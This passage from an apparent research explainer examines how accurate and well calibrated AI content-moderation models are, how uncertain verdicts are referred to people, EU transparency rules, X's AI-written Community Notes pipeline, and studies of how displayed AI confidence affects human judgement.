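| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
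| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a post that described coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a slur-free statement that public schools should not admit disabled children.

Reviewing the least confident half lowered the error rate on the rest by 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points. Reviewing a random half would catch 50% of the errors. Using confidence to choose the half caught more than that for every model, but the advantage was smallest where error rates were highest. A third of Llama's unreviewed verdicts were still wrong. Few large platforms could have people read half of all posts. If reviewers read only a fifth, Gemma's error rate on the remainder falls from 17.3% to 12.6%, and Llama's from 46.4% to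 43.3%.

All six models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict, but it could change which posts go to a person. At Gemma's fitted temperature of about 6.2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.68, so a platform that sends posts to a person when confidence is below 0.8 would now send that post too.

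As with hallucination detectors, a lower ECE doesn't mean that a model makes fewer errors. Before any correction, OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B had nearly the same ECE (0.127 and 0.126), but OLMo made more than twice as many errors.

The prompt caused some of the errors. In the main test, option A meant "flag" and option B meant "do not flag". When the researcher swapped the letters on three of the datasets, Llama's average false alarm rate fell from 88% to 37%. On a dataset of moral judgements, the swap raised the share of harmless items OLMo flagged from 3% to 73% and lowered the share of harmful items it missed from 80% to 2%. Rewording the instructions usually had a smaller effect. A platform should therefore measure error rates with the exact prompt it will use.

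The other four models are guards, which developers train specifically for moderation. With the moral judgements left out, they flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless items, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. Their miss rates ranged from 11% to 50%. ShieldGemma missed the most, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Harmful posts are much rarer on most platforms than in this benchmark. *Safety-Flag* calculates that OLMo's errors do the least total harm of the compared models when harmful posts are rare and both kinds of error are equally harmful. But if 1% of 10,000 posts are harmful, OLMo would wrongly flag about 970 posts and miss 54, while leaving every post up would produce 100 errors. At that base rate, automatic removal with OLMo makes sense only if a missed post is more than about 21 times as harmful as a wrongful removal.

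### Newer decision models

Nine of the ten models in *Safety-Flag* have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so its error rates are a poor guide to the best current systems. In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla tested two newer decision models, Jev and Laya. Jev is the model that Li, Miao and colleagues compared with GPT-6 Astra as a judge of hallucinations. Both models return a confidence score with each verdict. The table shows the results if a platform accepts verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8 and refers the rest to a person.

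| Test | Model | Accuracy on all posts | Verdicts trusted | Accuracy of trusted verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModerationBench (posts from Bluesky) | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain (offensive posts) | Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| PluRule (Reddit rules) | Jev | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| ModerationBench | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
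| PluRule | Laya | 37.1% | 4.4% | 56.0% |

Jev's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well on ModerationBench, where the model only had to choose between safe and unsafe. About a third of the verdicts below 0.8 were wrong, so reviewers would have had errors to correct. On PluRule, where the model had to name the rule that a comment broke or answer that it broke none, nearly a third of the verdicts that passed the 0.8 threshold were wrong. A threshold that a platform has tested on general harmful content may therefore not work for the rules of individual communities.

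Laya's confidence scores were of little use on ModerationBench. The verdicts trusted on the basis of those scores were slightly less accurate than its verdicts overall, and a program that called every post safe would have been right 70% of the time.

Applying some rules requires information that the post doesn't contain. With a fuller version of the input, Jev was right on 65% of comments in tests of civility rules, 51% for spoilers and 45% for reposts, compared with 50% for answering "no rules broken" every time. A comment alone doesn't show whether someone has posted the same thing before, so a human reviewer who sees only the comment would have the same problem.

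Earlier decisions can supply some of the missing context. On HateModerate, which covers 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy, Jev picked exactly the right outcome for 29.4% of sentences when given the written policies. Adding five similar sentences with their labels raised this to 51.6%. Reviewers' decisions could therefore make later automatic verdicts more accurate, though Mazzoni and Failla warn that retrieved decisions may also reproduce past inconsistencies or bias.

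### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

The models so far supply a single confidence score. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, combine several signals into a better one. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads a post and a rule and answers with one of four numbers, which stand for "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". It also states its confidence.
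2. Software extracts features from the reply. They include the probability of the most likely answer, its lead over the second, the entropy over the five most likely tokens, the stated confidence, and whether the model chose an inconclusive answer.
3. A ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty on large weights, uses the features to predict whether the verdict is right. A calibrator turns the result into a probability.
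4. If the probability is below a threshold, the post goes to a person.

Bachar and colleagues tested the system on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For gpt-4o-mini on the texts, the predictor separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the best single feature. For gpt-4o, the two scores were almost the same, at 0.906 and 0.905. The predictor had a higher AUROC than any single feature for all seven models tested on the texts, but for only three of the nine tested on the videos. This may be partly because it had about 800 labelled examples to learn from for the videos, compared with 3,500 for the texts.

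Asking the model to reason step by step raised its confidence without improving calibration, so the reported results come from direct answers.

The two inconclusive answers are meant to show why a case is hard. If a blurred video might show either blood or ketchup, the evidence is missing, and Bachar and colleagues would send the case to a senior reviewer. A different problem arises when a video clearly shows a cartoon character drinking beer but the rule on alcohol doesn't mention cartoons. Clarifying the rule would settle all similar cases, not just the one a reviewer would see. Bachar and colleagues recommend using such cases to update the policy or retrain the model.

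The distinction is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Removing the inconclusive answers from the features raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models, so these answers help predict errors. The experiments don't test whether the model gives the right reason for its doubt, or whether handling the two kinds of case differently improves moderation. Inconclusive answers made up less than 5% of the data.

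### The saving that counts errors twice

For gpt-4o-mini on the texts, Bachar and colleagues report that referral lowered costs to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict. Most of that saving is an artefact of their cost formula:

$$C = c_{mis} M + (c_{rev} - c_{mis}) K + c_{rev} U$$

Here M is the number of wrong verdicts that the system trusts, K the number of wrong verdicts it refers, and U the number of right verdicts it refers. An error costs c_mis and a review costs c_rev. Catching an error already lowers the total, because the error no longer counts in M. The formula then subtracts c_mis a second time for each error in K. The plain cost is the missed errors plus the reviews:

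$$C_{plain} = c_{mis} M + c_{rev} (K + U)$$

The published figures are detailed enough to recalculate the result:

- The test contained 150 wrong verdicts, and trusting all of them cost $127, so one error costs 127/150 = $0.847.
- A review costs about 0.64 times as much, or $0.542.
- The system referred 148 verdicts, so the reviews cost 148 × 0.542 = $80.2.
- The formula gives $38 only if the reviewers caught about 100 errors and 50 got through, since 50 × 0.847 + 80.2 − 100 × 0.847 = 37.9.
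- The plain cost is therefore 50 × 0.847 + 80.2 = $122.6.

Referral saved about $4, or roughly 3%, rather than $89. The published F1 scores imply a slightly better result, in which referral catches 105 errors, costs about $118 and saves 7%. By the same calculation, referral costs more than trusting every verdict for five of the seven models tested on the texts. With gpt-4.1-mini, for example, it costs about $140.

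Referral saves so little in this example because a review costs 64% as much as an error, so it lowers the total cost only when more than 64% of the referred verdicts are wrong. For gpt-4o-mini, between 68% and 71% were wrong. The double credit makes the break-even point appear to be 32%, so a threshold chosen to minimise the published formula will refer too many posts.

The check of other review prices also has a problem. As reviews become more expensive, the relative cost for gpt-4o-mini falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178, but a higher review price could never lower the cost if the same posts were referred each time.

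The predictor still improves on the best single feature, which needed 331 reviews, at a plain cost of more than $200, to catch between 103 and 117 of gpt-4o-mini's errors. The predictor caught nearly as many with 148 reviews. If one error cost as much as ten reviews, the predictor would reduce gpt-4o-mini's total cost by about 57%. These figures assume that reviewers are always right, which is doubtful if they see the model's verdict and tend to accept it.

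### Legal duties in the European Union

A platform can't set its referral rule on cost alone if the law requires human involvement. The main law in the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), has separate duties for reporting on automated moderation and for handling users' complaints.

Under Article 15, online services must publish reports on their moderation at least once a year. According to the European Commission, these should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems. Services must also describe how they use automation, its precise purposes and any safeguards, according to the Commission's reporting instructions. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

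Under Article 20, a user can ask a platform to reconsider removing their post. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, and forbids platforms from deciding it solely by automated means. Platforms can still remove the post automatically at first, so a high confidence score can justify skipping human review for that decision, but not for the complaint.

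Users can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists disputes about both posts that platforms removed and posts they left up, so people can challenge misses as well as false alarms.

### What platforms disclose

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common, machine-readable template for the reports. The largest platforms must complete it every six months and publish it within two months of the end of each period. Their first reports in this format were due in February 2026. The common format makes it easier to compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms, but it doesn't make the accuracy figures meaningful.

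If 1% of posts are harmful, software that flags nothing is 99% accurate. To judge a moderation system, an outsider therefore needs its precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches. Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who formerly worked on trust and safety data at Canva, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the EU's Digital Services Act requires neither. He also calls the accuracy indicators published so far essentially meaningless.

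Reports include the number of appeals and their results. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users have appealed internally since the Digital Services Act began to apply. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

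Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts, users appeal 500,000 of the removals and the platform reverses 30% of those. If it decides every appeal correctly, 150,000 of the appealed removals were wrong, which is 1.5% of all removals. The true share of wrongful removals could be anywhere from 1.5%, if the other 9.5 million were all right, to 96.5%, if they were all wrong. The figures also include reversals of decisions made by people, and they contain little information about harmful posts that nobody reported.

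Changes over time can still be informative. Davy shows that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in one quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. He infers that at least some of the extra actions were against acceptable posts. He can't estimate how many, because Meta doesn't publish its precision.

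Platforms could measure precision by having people label a random sample of removed posts. Recall takes more work to measure because it also requires a sample of the posts left up, and few of those break the rules. If one in a thousand does, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 posts to find 100 misses. Davy reports that large platforms already use such measures internally. He suggests that regulators press the largest platforms to include these measures in their annual risk reports, and that approved researchers request them under the law's data-access provisions.

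## How do predicted ratings filter AI-written fact-checks on X?

On X, volunteers do some of the work that other platforms pay reviewers to do. Community Notes, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, lets users write short corrections to misleading posts, with links to sources. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The note appears under the post for everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In September 2025, X began to let AI programs propose notes too. X's own program, the largest, uses a series of models to predict how raters will judge a note, mostly before any rater has seen it.

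### Why a majority isn't enough

With a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could attach notes to the smaller camp's posts at will. X's software therefore tries to separate the support a note gets because raters share its viewpoint from the support it gets for other reasons. It codes ratings as 1, 0.5 or 0 and predicts how rater u will rate note n. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula:

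$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the rater's generosity, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. The terms f_u and f_n, which the software learns from patterns in past ratings, place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this scale closely matches left and right in politics. A note appears only if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some further conditions.

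Suppose that μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for every rater, and that each rater is at either +1 or −1 on the scale. The 90 raters at +1 all call a note helpful, and the 10 at −1 all call it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.2. That i_n is too low, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. If the ratings instead average 0.8 in both groups, f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5, which is high enough for the note to be shown.

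The software also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that a note with k ratings needs average support, after subtracting the other terms, of at least

$$0.40 \left(1 + \frac{8.97}{k}\right)$$

A note needs support of 0.76 to pass with 10 ratings and 0.44 with 100. The note with support of 0.5 would need about 36 ratings. The penalty makes it harder for a few friends to get a note approved, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports with the news site Indicator that 88% of all notes remain in the category "needs more ratings". Laprevotte looked at 529,847 such notes that met the main scorer's other conditions. About a third would pass if they got more ratings like the ones they already had.

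### From a post to a draft

X has a reason to predict ratings because they are scarce. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, describes X's own program, the Community Writer, as it ran from 2 to 29 June 2026. The table lists the program's main scoring models in the order it uses them.

| Model | What it works from | What it predicts or checks |
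| --- | --- | --- |
| Notable Post Model | The post, its author and reactions so far | Whether the post will get a helpful note from any writer |
| ClaimOpinion | The post and a draft | Whether raters will find that the draft addresses the claim without adding opinion |
| Helpfulness Rejector | The post, the draft and its own searches | Whether raters will find the note helpful |
| Recent Context Rejector | The draft and 200 recent notes | Whether the draft repeats a pattern that raters disliked |
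| Screenshot Rejector | Images of the post and of the sources | Whether the sources back up what the note says about a picture or video |
| Deletion Model | The first ratings | Whether the note will end up rated helpful |

Suppose someone posts a ten-year-old photo of a flooded airport and says it was taken this morning. The post enters the pipeline when users request a note or ask X's chatbot underneath it, "@grok is this true?" X sorts posts into four overlapping feeds by the strength of these signals. In June, the smallest feed received 428 posts a day and the largest received 24,389. Posts reach the largest feed fastest, because one user's question can be enough.

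The Notable Post Model, a small neural network, then determines whether a note is drafted for the photo. Its inputs are likes, reposts, views, the author's followers and history of notes, and a numerical summary of the text. It was trained on earlier posts, labelled by whether they received a helpful note. A post that few people see tends to get a low score, however false it is, because a note on it is unlikely to collect the ten ratings it effectively needs to appear.

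In the largest feed, this filter passed 116,649 of 682,889 posts, or 17.1%. Before filtering, the feed contained 73.4% of all the posts on X that had a helpful note written by a person, and afterwards it contained 55.8%. The filter therefore removed 83% of the feed's posts, including about 24% of those with helpful notes from people. That is a fairly good tradeoff, and the loss may be smaller in practice because a rejected post can return through the smallest feed, which has no such filter, if more users request a note. Readers also still got a correction on every post in this count, since people wrote notes for all of them. The count leaves out false posts that never received a helpful note from a person, where a missing AI note would matter most.

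If the airport photo passes, two versions of Grok search the web and X and write up to three drafts each. One of them, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* had proposed this kind of training a year earlier, in 2025, under the name reinforcement learning from community feedback. Either version can decline to write if the post isn't misleading or if it can't find good enough sources. This stage of the pipeline deals most directly with truth, but it produces only a draft or a refusal, without a probability that the draft is correct.

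ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version. It is a small text classifier that cannot search, so it could choose a neutral, fluent draft with the wrong year for the flood over a clumsier one with the right year.

### From a draft to a deleted note

The draft then goes to the rejecting models. The Helpfulness Rejector is another customised Grok. Its threshold drops as more users request a note, so the same draft could pass on a post with many requests but fail on one with few. The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the program's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. Its instructions allow it to reject only drafts that share a specific, identifiable pattern with the failures.

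The Screenshot Rejector comes closest to an ordinary fact-check. It applies only to posts with pictures or video. If the note says the airport photo is old, a linked source must contain exactly the same photo. A draft that fails the first check gets three more and must pass all three. The model tests whether the source supports the note, but the source itself can be wrong, as with the outdated page about *Titanic*.

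Across all the feeds and second attempts, the published counts add up to about 239,850 cases in which the program drafted a note for a post. It submitted notes in about 40,050 of these cases, and X showed a note to everyone in 3,637. Models thus filtered out five out of six drafts before any volunteer could rate them, and X showed about 9% of the rest to everyone.

After a note is submitted, the Deletion Model estimates every 60 seconds whether it will succeed, using the latest counts of helpful and unhelpful ratings from each of three viewpoint groups and the reasons raters ticked. It can delete a note after three ratings if its confidence is very high, and it uses a less strict threshold from five ratings onwards. Even if 60% of raters would find a note helpful and the rest would not, the first three ratings would all be negative 6.4% of the time. Data on raters' viewpoints helps the model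 discount a one-sided start, but a deleted note gets no more ratings, so there is no way to check whether it would have recovered.

Over the four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes shown, and used 22% of all ratings. By these shares, it needed about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as all other writers combined. Its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as theirs, and each used about 40% as many ratings. Most of its advantage therefore comes from using fewer ratings per note, and early deletion must account for some of that saving.

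### Do raters prefer notes by AI?

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used Grok to gather evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The AI writer proposed 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

That comparison is unfair to the AI, which could respond only after enough users had flagged a post. Its notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings. Neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was almost the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.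 Since a note needs support from both left- and right-leaning raters, the overall preference for AI notes may do little to get them shown.

Li and Bakker recalculated the helpfulness scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. With these scores, 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes would have appeared, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

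Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They praised AI notes for good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%) and criticised them less often as argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). Among raters who found fault with a note, 24.0% marked the AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% the human ones, which is not a clear difference. The preference for AI notes therefore seems to come from sourcing and tone, with no sign that raters noticed fewer factual errors in them. Raters were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary (37% against 26%), often because the program had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

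R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examines 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. It finds that X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. But AI accounts and people wrote about different posts. In Li and Bakker's data, X also showed 18.0% of human notes on posts that users had flagged for AI writers, about twice the general human rate. The choice of posts could therefore explain most of the gap that R Street found.

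R Street also reports that, among notes that received a final verdict of helpful or unhelpful, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful. Combined with the shares of notes shown, these figures imply that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes got a verdict. R Street suggests that directing raters to the more successful writers could nearly double the corrections that readers see. This assumes that notes without a verdict are as good as those that attracted enough raters, which is doubtful. A program can also raise its success rate among notes with a verdict by deleting its failing notes early, without writing better ones.

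### Accurate notes that never appear

None of these studies measured whether the notes were true. Some evidence suggests that successful notes usually are. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But those notes predate the AI writers and cover a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

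Accurate notes often fail to appear when the subject divides people by party. During the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer posted a screenshot of the Associated Press results page in the middle of an update and presented the changing numbers as fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. DiResta writes in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that county records and the agency's explanation contradicted the claim, and that a federal prosecutor looked into it and found nothing. People and AI programs proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

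A model trained on outcomes like these will correctly learn that notes on disputed vote counts rarely succeed. This table uses invented numbers to show how that affects a filter.

| Note | Probability that it is true | Probability that raters find it helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The airport photo is ten years old | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The vote count was not rigged | 0.99 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.10 on predicted helpfulness, the program would submit the note about the airport and withhold the one about the election, although the election note is more likely to be true. Better calibration wouldn't change this. The election note's score of 0.03 may already be perfectly calibrated, since 3% of such notes do succeed.

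X's rules for AI writers have a similar effect. A program's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is roughly the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 20% allows 500 notes a day, 10% allows 50, and 4% allows about 12. An accurate note that raters disagree about adds to the total but not to the helpful count, so a developer who concentrates on elections may get a small limit. The rule also protects volunteers from large numbers of bad notes. It is strict, since the average human writer would have a hit rate of about 1.4% by the figures that Miller and colleagues give.

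DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several election cycles, faced other obstacles when she built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms. Her program looks for requests about US elections, and several models triage the posts, draft notes and check one another's work. She approves each note before submission. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Even when an election official has publicly explained an incident on Facebook, her program has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the explanation. New rumours are harder still, because someone who knows about the events has to investigate first, and some rumours turn out to be true.

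### What NewsGuard counted

Two weeks before the midterms of 3 November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, announced that Community Notes had failed to flag "93.1% of false claims" about the elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) quotes the announcement and adds that only 13 posts had notes. If those 13 are the remaining 6.9%, NewsGuard checked about 188 posts.

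The 93.1% figure thus refers to posts, many of which repeated the same claim. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes it as a share of the posts examined and separately reports that posts spreading 23 of 27 false claims (85%) went unflagged. Reading 93.1% as the share of distinct false claims without a correction would overestimate that share.

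The count also doesn't show at what stage a correction failed. Perhaps nobody wrote a note on a given post, a model withheld the draft, or volunteers could see the note but it never became public. In 2024, before X had AI writers, the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about US elections and found that 209 of them, or 74%, displayed no accurate note (Fortune, 2024). The two samples are too different to show that coverage has become worse, but they suggest that adding AI writers hasn't solved the problem for elections.

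### Do human raters still decide?

X has answered concerns about AI writers by pointing to the people who rate the notes. When it announced the AI writers in July 2025, its message was "Humans still in charge", Indicator reported. Miller and colleagues write that "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show on X". Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator in 2026 that people "clearly value notes from AI".

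In the last step, an AI note appears only if human raters agree on it, and more than 90% of X's own submissions don't get that agreement. People can also write notes on any post, including posts the models skip. In June, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

Raters can veto the program's notes, but they vote only on the notes that the models let through. In the largest feed, the Notable Post Model removed about 566,000 posts in four weeks, and volunteers never saw most of the drafts that Grok wrote for the remaining posts. Most of those models were trained on past ratings, so the filter does reflect raters' tastes, but volunteers have no way to request a rejected draft that they would have liked.

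Miller and colleagues view the division of labour more favourably. On 42% of posts with a helpful note, no person had proposed one, which they interpret as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need for an alternative. That is surely true of some people, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because a program usually proposes one first. Among posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time.

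X itself ran most of the successful AI accounts, as its paper and code later revealed. In May 2026, before this was known, Indicator had described power over Community Notes as moving to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In September, according to DiResta, six accounts running X's program, the Community Writer, produced over 90% of AI notes and 55% of all the notes that X showed. Miller and colleagues stress that the program uses the public interface and obeys the same quotas as everyone else's. DiResta objects that outsiders have to pay for Grok and for access to posts, which X's engineers get free. By her count, about 9% of the notes from X's accounts succeed, which is no better than the rate for other leading AI writers and worse than the rate for some of the most prolific people. X's share may therefore be due more to the number of notes it writes than to their quality.

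A false note can also mislead people even if volunteers keep X from displaying it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly dated new MSNBC footage of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. A vote on helpfulness could not have prevented this, but a filter that rejected probable falsehoods before submission would have helped.

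X has tried giving volunteers more influence over the text through a separate feature, Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note and revises it using raters' suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that factual corrections were among the suggestions most likely to be included in the next version and that the feedback made notes more helpful. But these notes appeared less often than those written by people or AI alone, largely because they received too few ratings.

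Collaborative Notes also have a filter that uses a language model's estimate of accuracy, which is closer to a confidence score as the first section uses the term. However, the software can try up to ten times to produce a draft that passes its filters. If the accuracy filter let through 10% of false drafts, and each attempt were a new false draft with an independent score, at least one of ten would pass 65% of the time. Real attempts are probably less independent, but the error rate of a single check still understates the chance that a false draft will pass after repeated attempts.

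X could test its claim by releasing a random sample of rejected drafts to raters and counting how many succeed. Such a trial looks feasible, because the Community Writer already submits a second note on a random 10% of posts where both versions of Grok have a draft that passes. The trial would measure how often the models wrongly predict the raters' judgments. To learn how many accurate corrections the models discard, X would also need fact-checkers to judge the same drafts without seeing the ratings.

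## Do people judge better when they see an AI's confidence?

When software refers a doubtful case to a person, the review screen can show the AI's verdict, its confidence score, its evidence or only the case itself. Showing the score is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions. Many studies measure something else, such as how much people trust the system or how often they agree with it. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had doubted a response trusted the model more after seeing factuality scores, while people who had believed the response trusted the model less. These changes in trust don't show whether people got better at spotting errors.

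### Numbers, reasoning steps and highlighted words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured trust, agreement and correct decisions. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from gpt-4o-mini, and half of those answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one number for the whole answer, as a number for each reasoning step, or as red shading on doubtful words. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

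| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct decisions | Confidence in the AI (1–5) | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No score | 67.4% | 65.7% | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| One number | 65.7% | 61.7% | 3.50 | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.44 | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 3.62 | 4.16 |

Highlighting raised agreement with right answers from 83% to 89% and with wrong answers from 52% to 57%, so accuracy didn't improve. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words were safe to trust. Showing reasoning steps was meant to encourage caution, but it led people to check less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without scores, and opened fewer links.

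None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but 48 people per group may have been too few to detect a small benefit or harm. The researchers also left the model's scores unadjusted, including high confidence in wrong answers, and better scores might have helped more.

### What people think the model knows

Without a score, people judge a model's reliability from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

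In a second experiment, the explanations said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". When the researchers selected only the cases where this wording matched the model's actual confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better.

However, their own answers didn't improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people much if they have no better one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people also struggled when the AI had low confidence. In another experiment, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but didn't improve their accuracy.

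### AI fact-checks of headlines

Fact-checks usually give readers a verdict rather than a score. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. They measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points, or half a standard deviation. Discernment was 4.5 points lower with fact-checks by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

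ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false, and belief in those fell by 13 points. It was unsure about two false headlines, and belief in those rose by 9 points, although two headlines are too few to show a general pattern.

Newer models are better at recognising true headlines. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), GPT-5.1 with web search labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version and the type of headline. Across two studies, 705 participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, discussed it with the chatbot and rated it again.

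| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. "Unverifiable" verdicts usually lowered trust too, even in true headlines in the first study, so a fact-checker that abstains can still influence its readers. No group rated the headlines twice without the chatbot, so some of the change could come from thinking about them again. But trust moved in the direction of the verdict whether or not it was right, so the verdict probably caused most of the change.

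Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True*, also found a benefit. In their experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines. These results probably differ from the older one for ChatGPT largely because of the accuracy of the verdicts.

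### Automation bias and its opposite

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. For example, a moderator might remove a harmless post because the software flagged it, or overlook a harmful post because the software didn't. The size of the effect depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

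A displayed score can influence people even when it carries no information about whether the AI is right. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight claims and showed them the AI's certainty. The researchers chose the claims so that high certainty was as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones. People still accepted 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty.

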